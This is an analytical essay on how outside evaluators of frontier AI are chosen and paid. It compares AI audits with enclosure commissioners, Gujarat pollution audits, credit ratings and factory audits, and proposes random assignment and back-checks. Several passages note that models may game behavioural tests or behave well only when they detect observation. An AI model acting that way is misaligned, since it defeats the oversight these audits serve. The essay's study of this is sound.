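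A company sets its own standards for the controls under audit and may hire its auditor a month before settling them, which puts the auditor in an awkward position.

Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits of the kind she discusses. She objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might even hire the firm that had helped to design its controls, which New York's short rules on software used in hiring would forbid.

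Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins and independent reviews of auditors' work. She also recommends accreditation where appropriate, which would benefit a firm that already has it and could disadvantage newer evaluators. Her description of the gap is still sound. She also warns that customers can mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system, and this applies to her own industry too.

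Anthropic cited the Accord when it announced METR's new access, so it may count METR's work towards its commitment. Another signatory could meet the same commitment by paying a firm to do a much narrower check.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a way for readers to tell a narrow check from a thorough one. An audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, depending on how much the auditor had to take the company's word for:

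| Level | What it involves | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best practice of early 2026, with considerable reliance on information from the company | A baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
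| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's autumn assessment, which used interviews and staffing data, seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although it covered only one question. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse of models, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They also want audits to examine how the company makes safety decisions, because a model that performs well in tests can still be dangerous if thieves can steal it.

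A label like AAL-2 indicates how deeply an auditor looked, but not whether the auditor wanted to find problems. To address this, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people observe a cooling-off period before leaving a developer for an auditor, or vice versa. They also recommend that auditors should choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the company's. Under their proposal, the company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions.

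They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. These would stop a developer from picking the auditor that accepted the narrowest scope or the most redactions. But a developer could still shop for the most lenient judgment, as bond issuers do, unless someone else chose the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They would also create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate, audit or certify AI, including METR, and would probably get more work if governments took the paper's advice. But some of the proposals would also restrict those organisations, so the paper does not simply promote their interests.

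Writing in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outside auditor could cleanly verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model can do well on a behavioural test because its training taught it to game such tests.

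If Cotra is right, better rules for appointing evaluators would achieve less in AI than they did in Gujarat, where a second team could measure emissions from the same chimney. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that many people can judge it. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that current practice is far from this.

### Appointment under the EU code

The European Union has written more detailed terms than the Accord's. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it that year, and Meta declined.

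The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice normally requires a developer to have independent outsiders evaluate a model that could pose a systemic risk, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. The developer chooses these evaluators, who need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security. It must give them enough access and time, and may not store or analyse their test questions and the model's answers without their permission. From that data, the developer could learn what the evaluators were looking for and prepare its next model accordingly.

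A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one already assessed for the same risk. The second is when it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. After a failed search, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption is reasonable when evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer little reason to make the job attractive.

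The code is therefore stricter than the Accord about what an evaluator must know and be able to see, but it leaves the developer with about as much say in choosing the evaluator.

### The developers' reasons for choosing

Developers have serious reasons to keep choosing their own evaluators, and the strongest is security. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious people, and that some is commercially sensitive. A careless evaluator sent by a regulator might cause the harm that the evaluation was meant to prevent.

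Evaluators are also targets. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. It sorts private information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename (METR, 2026).

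These precautions would work just as well if someone other than the developer had chosen METR. A public body could vet evaluators for security, list those that passed, and assign one to each developer. The developer would need a chance to object to an evaluator, for instance one that also worked for a competitor. But objections could restore much of the developer's power to choose its evaluator. If the list had five names and a developer could strike out two, it could remove the two strictest.

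Experts are also in short supply. An evaluator has to know how tests go wrong, including when a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being observed. METR's website lists 27 technical staff. Its assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for eleven weeks). Four such assessments a year at each of the six companies that signed the Accord would take about 660 person-weeks, or roughly fourteen people working full-time. That is about half of METR's technical staff, to answer just one of the many questions that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to ask.

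With so few evaluators, a random draw might often select the one the developer would have picked. The draw would still have some value, because the evaluator would not owe the job to the developer. The researchers in Gujarat found more than enough auditors after they nearly doubled the fee, but training someone to assess a frontier model probably takes longer than training someone to sample wastewater.

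Developers also want to move fast. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. A developer that waited months for a regulator to name an evaluator might therefore get a report on a model it had already replaced. An outside body can also appoint auditors and still fail to get the work done, as happened in England, where councils' accounts went unaudited for years.

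But a public body could assign an evaluator to a developer for, say, three years, instead of choosing a new one for every model. The evaluator could then start work on each new model as soon as it existed. It would also come to know the company well, which saves time but can make it harder to stay critical.

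## What the cases share and where enclosure differs from AI auditing

Frontier developers hold most of the six powers involved in appointing an evaluator. In the other cases, different people often held different powers. A dash means there was no specific arrangement, or no clear evidence of one.

| Case | Selects | Pays | Sets the scope | Dismisses | Controls publication | Hears appeals | Measured result |
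|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure by private Act | Lord, tithe owner and other large owners | Owners, usually except the tithe owner | Promoters, through the Act | Owners filled vacancies | Commissioners issued the award | Quarter Sessions | Land inequality rose, for several possible reasons |
| Enclosure under the 1845 Act | Owners, by number and value | Owners | National commissioners, with owners' instructions | – | Valuer deposited a list of claims | National commissioners | – |
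| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory | Court-ordered scheme | Factory | Report went to factory and regulator | – | Compliance overstated by 28.8 points |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random draw | Central pool | Court-ordered scheme | Not the factory | Report went to factory and regulator | – | Compliance overstated by 5.4 points |
| Credit ratings | Issuer | Issuer | Agency, using the issuer's figures | Issuer | Issuer can leave opinions unpublished | – | S&P's grades rose when issuers began paying |
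| Listed American companies | Board committee | Company | PCAOB standards | Board committee | Opinion is public | – | Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings |
| English councils | PSAA | Council | National audit code | PSAA | Auditor | Courts | On-time audits fell from 97% to 1% |
| New York hiring software | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | City rules | Employer or vendor | Employer | – | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit |
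| Large EU platforms | Platform | Platform | EU law | Platform | EU law requires a public report | – | – |
| Frontier AI | Developer | Developer or donors | Developer | Developer | Developer can often redact | – | – |

The results measure different things, so they can't rank the systems. Only the two Gujarat rows come from an experiment.

### What recurs

In most of these systems, the party being examined can offer the same auditor more work or refuse it. An AI evaluator that takes no fees still needs the developer's permission to return. Even a very small client can influence an auditor this way. *Outsider Oversight* cites research finding that car owners were less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had failed their cars. Stations with more chances to sell other services also passed more cars that exceeded the limits. One driver's fee matters little to a station, but the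 station probably saw little risk that anyone would repeat the test.

Cottagers, factory neighbours, bond buyers and job applicants all had to live with judgments by people they had no part in choosing. A vote would have helped them only if it counted people as well as property. Even then, they would have needed to know enough to tell a strict candidate from a lenient one.

Private information caused trouble at both South Dalton and Enron. John Hall knew the South Dalton acreages and kept them from the sellers, while Enron's managers kept information from their auditor. An AI evaluator can face both problems at once, because a developer can limit what it sees and what it tells the public. Better access solves only the problem of what the evaluator sees, and it leaves readers more dependent on the evaluator's word.

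Rules against conflicts of interest were common, but they often failed because no one was willing to enforce them. The owners at Etton dropped a valid objection to a landowner's agent because they wanted the enclosure. A large EU platform has to check the independence of the auditor it chooses. By contrast, the SEC, whose staff had no stake in the ratings the client wanted, enforced its limit on income from a single client when it refused Egan-Jones an exemption.

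These similarities do not prove that the method of appointment caused each failure. Scandals leave more records than honest work, so a collection like this one will contain too many scandals. Audits of English councils also collapsed while the auditors were independent.

### Factory audits in global supply chains

A much larger set of records comes from factories that make clothes, toys and electronics for international brands. Many brands require these factories to follow a code of conduct on issues like child labour, working hours and fire exits, and send auditors to look for violations. These audits can miss deadly problems. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits, weeks after auditors certified its working conditions.

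Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest supply-chain auditing firms carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, about 70 per cent of them in China. The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared audits of the same factory with one another, so permanent differences between factories could not affect the result. They also adjusted for the year, the number of auditors, how many times the firm had audited the factory before, and other factors.

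Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations (5.9 versus 6.5) when the factory or an intermediary paid for the audit than when the brand paid. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference is about 3 to 13 per cent.

The brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and the same firm did all the audits, so a factory that paid had usually not chosen its auditor. In a few cases the factory may have done so, but leaving out the group of audits that contained those cases still gave a reduction of about 6 per cent. The study is therefore a better test of payment alone than the Gujarat experiment, which changed payment, selection and checking together. The modest effect suggests that moving the fee to a neutral fund without changing anything else may not achieve much.

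However, the study has no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks, so it cannot rule out that a factory had fewer real violations in the years when it paid, but interviews with people in the business suggested that brands did not decide who paid based on a factory's record. The auditing firm also assigned auditors mostly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that factories were getting lenient ones.

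Short and colleagues found that the make-up of the audit team mattered too:

| Audit team | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| At least one member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| Most highly trained member had taken one more course | 2% more |
| All women, compared with all men | 6% more |
| Men and women, compared with all men | 7% more |
| At least one member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |

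Returning auditors may have recorded fewer violations because they had become friendly with the managers, or because they looked in the same places as last time. But teams recorded more violations as their longest-serving member gained auditing experience, with the increase levelling off after about six years. An auditing firm could therefore send experienced auditors who are new to the factory. This would avoid some of the problems of changing firms, which in Italy seemed to leave new auditors struggling to understand the business.

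The difference between male and female auditors may be partly specific to factory audits. The researchers' interviews suggested that female factory workers spoke more openly to female auditors. The same effect could matter when an AI evaluator interviews a developer's staff, but there is less reason to expect it when the evaluator runs software tests.

### Where the comparison fails

Enclosure commissioners decided between parties, while AI evaluators report on one company to people outside it. On a panel of commissioners, the tithe owner's nominee could object if the lord's nominee favoured the lord too much. An AI evaluator may show its draft to the developer, but nobody in that discussion represents the public, which makes capture by the developer more likely. Developers may gain little from a lenient report for now, because under the White House Accord no regulator has to act on it. They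 would gain much more from a lenient evaluator if a government made the release of a model depend on the report.

AI evaluators also have far fewer possible clients. Enclosures were so frequent that a commissioner who offended one landowner could look for work in another parish. Only six companies signed the Accord, so an evaluator that earned equal fees from all six would get about 17 per cent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions typically see a threat to independence when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees is therefore probably easier to capture than a busy commissioner was.

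Evaluators have some bargaining power because they are scarce. All six signatories of the Accord have the same end-of-year deadline for hiring an auditor. At the start of the year, Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. A developer that dismissed a respected evaluator might struggle to find another, but it could hire a less qualified firm instead, because the Accord sets no minimum qualifications.

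Being able to retest a model makes capture less likely. Once commissioners had signed an award, owners had little hope of changing it, whereas anybody can buy access to a publicly released model and repeat a test. An evaluator that reported a false score would risk exposure for as long as the model remained available, which raises p in the inequality for softening a report.

That protection is limited. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model without giving outsiders early access to the new version, so a second test may produce a different result even if both tests were honest. Outsiders also can't retest a developer's internal systems or examine evidence it has redacted. Some mistakes would be as hard to undo as an enclosure award. If a company left its security unchanged because of a lenient report and thieves copied its model, a later test could not undo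 the theft.

The people who lost out from enclosure lived in the parish, and many knew which plot or grazing right they would lose. The people an AI failure might harm are scattered, and most cannot know in advance that they will be harmed, so few of them will study an evaluator's report. This probably makes capture somewhat more likely, but the effect is uncertain. Even people who are easy to identify as losers may not resist. John Sherwood did not, and he hoped to rent a farm from the buyer. Journalists and foreign regulators who criticise an AI developer usually have much less to fear from the company.

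Some of the people who lose out would be easier to identify if they could report harm to a central body. *Outsider Oversight* proposes a national reporting system for algorithms, and cites a study of nursing homes in which complaints predicted the results of later inspections. But such reports can mislead. For example, people in poorer areas complain less about problems in their streets. Reports would also come too late to prevent the first serious accident.

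Finally, people knew more about valuing land than they now know about measuring AI risk. Commissioners and valuers could quarrel, as they did at Hartwell, but they could walk the same field and compare rents. Brundage and colleagues say that AI auditing lacks universally accepted criteria that are detailed enough. An evaluator can therefore interpret weak evidence generously without breaking any rule, and it is very hard to prove that interpretation wrong. This makes capture more likely and harder to distinguish from honest disagreement.

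Clearer standards would help but would not remove the problem. *Outsider Oversight* describes a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time on how to apply the health code.

### Lessons drawn from other industries in 2022

*Outsider Oversight*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues, was an earlier attempt to learn from other kinds of auditing. It classified thirteen audit systems, mostly American, ranging from organic food labels to nursing homes. Ten used third-party auditors. In six of those, the company under audit chose and paid a private auditor. In the other four, a regulator was in charge and public officials did the work. None of the ten had a regulator choosing a private auditor, which is roughly the arrangement the Gujarat experiment tested.

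The six systems that let companies choose their auditors all required accreditation, but only two required any rotation. For listed companies' accounts, the lead partner must change but the audit firm need not. Raji and her colleagues warned that an outside audit could be little better than an internal one if the company chose and paid the auditor, decided what the auditor could see and had to do little about the results. They recommended that a regulator or accrediting body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the work. They also wanted an oversight board like the PCAOB and a register of audit results.

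The paper treats the Gujarat experiment as evidence about payment, although the experiment tested several changes at once. The paper does acknowledge that safeguards may depend on one another. For example, access may matter only if the auditor is also independent.

Access has changed the most since 2022. Raji and her colleagues considered lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing, and described how Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to researchers studying its advertisements. METR had far more access for its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, but it still needed an invitation, and uninvited researchers have gained much less.

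Governments also have more expertise. According to the 2022 paper, public agencies probably couldn't do this work, but by January 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. A public evaluator doesn't need a developer's fees, but it still needs the developer's cooperation unless it has a legal right of access.

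Evaluators have begun to write common rules too. Several of them, including METR and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under a standard called AEF-1, payment should not depend on the result, and evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest. Evaluators who follow the standard can refuse bad terms, but a developer can still look for an evaluator who doesn't follow it.

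There has been much less progress on who chooses and pays auditors. The New York and EU rules that Raji and her colleagues criticised when they were proposals are now in force, and companies still choose their own auditors under both. India has made more progress on this with its pollution auditors than any of the AI arrangements has with evaluators.

### Assigning evaluators from a small pool

Random assignment can work with a small pool, as long as the pool contains more than one suitable evaluator. Suppose four evaluators could do a job and one of them is lenient. A developer that knew which one could hire it every time, while a random draw would select it only a quarter of the time.

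The pool of qualified auditors may really be small for some subjects. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Apollo Research in deception by AI models, so neither could easily replace the other. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further, because many experts own shares in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclosed theirs.

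If the pool of auditors is small, a public body could draw only the lead auditor at random and let that auditor bring in specialists. It could also replace some of a team's members while keeping the same organisation. The factory audits suggest replacing members would help a little, since teams with a returning member recorded 4 per cent fewer violations than teams without one.

A developer could still reward a lenient evaluator with free tokens or better access to the next model, so the body that made the draw would need to guarantee every evaluator the same minimum access.

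Paying evaluators from a central fund doesn't require a large pool. Brundage and colleagues suggest several sources, including insurers, an industry levy, large customers and a fund run by a regulator. They favour insurers and regulators because both have reasons to want an accurate assessment, but they don't recommend a specific model. But an insurer only has a financial reason to care about the losses it covers, and some insurers already exclude harm from AI. A catastrophe could also cost far more than any policy would pay.

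Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on how auditors are paid. The commitments Stan lists for that date require developers to hire auditors but do not change who pays them. A central fund to pay auditors would also make little difference to METR, which needs access from developers rather than fees.

Disqualification rules would be easy to write for AI auditors. To avoid the problem at Etton, though, someone other than the developer would have to receive the evaluator's disclosures and have the power to reject the evaluator. The 1845 Act is a useful model because it let the national commissioners choose the valuer if the owners could not agree on one. A developer that insisted on a conflicted evaluator could lose the right to choose in the same way.

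A register of audits would also work with few evaluators. If it listed every audit when the work began and kept the entry even if the developer withdrew, readers could see which reports never appeared. This would reveal silent exits like those METR's pilot allowed, and show when a developer had asked several evaluators and published only the best result.

### Back-checks without an agreed measurement

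A second team can repeat a test of a model's abilities if the developer has not changed the model, but judgments about risk need a different kind of check.

One way to check for bias is to give the same evidence to two teams, one chosen by the developer and the other by a public body, and ask each for a judgment before it sees the other's. A consistent gap between their judgments would be a sign of bias even if nobody knew the true level of risk. Jiang and colleagues used much the same idea when they compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

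The small number of developers makes this method slow. Suppose that both teams score the remaining risk on a ten-point scale. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores and b is the average bias, the number of paired audits needed for the bias to reach twice its standard error is

n = (2s / b)²

If s is 2 points and teams chosen by developers score the risk 1 point too low on average, then n is 16 pairs. Six developers with one paired audit each per year would take nearly three years to produce them. Detecting a bias of half a point would take 64 pairs, or more than ten years. The Gujarat study had hundreds of factories and many readings from each.

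The individual comparisons would be useful even if statistics took a long time to accumulate. If one team called a risk acceptable and the other did not, each could explain which evidence led to its conclusion. In a randomised trial cited in *Outsider Oversight*, training and peer review made food inspections more accurate and consistent. Agreement between two AI evaluators would be weaker evidence of accuracy, because both might rely on the same flawed test.

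Evaluators can also make their judgments easier to check by recording their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. An evaluator that had written down which score would be too dangerous could not quietly raise the limit after the model exceeded it. It could still set the limit too high at the start, so the second team would need to review the criteria as well as the results.

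A back-check depends on the second team seeing the same evidence as the first. A developer that can redact evidence or refuse access can prevent this, so the second team would need a right of access written into law or into the first evaluator's contract.
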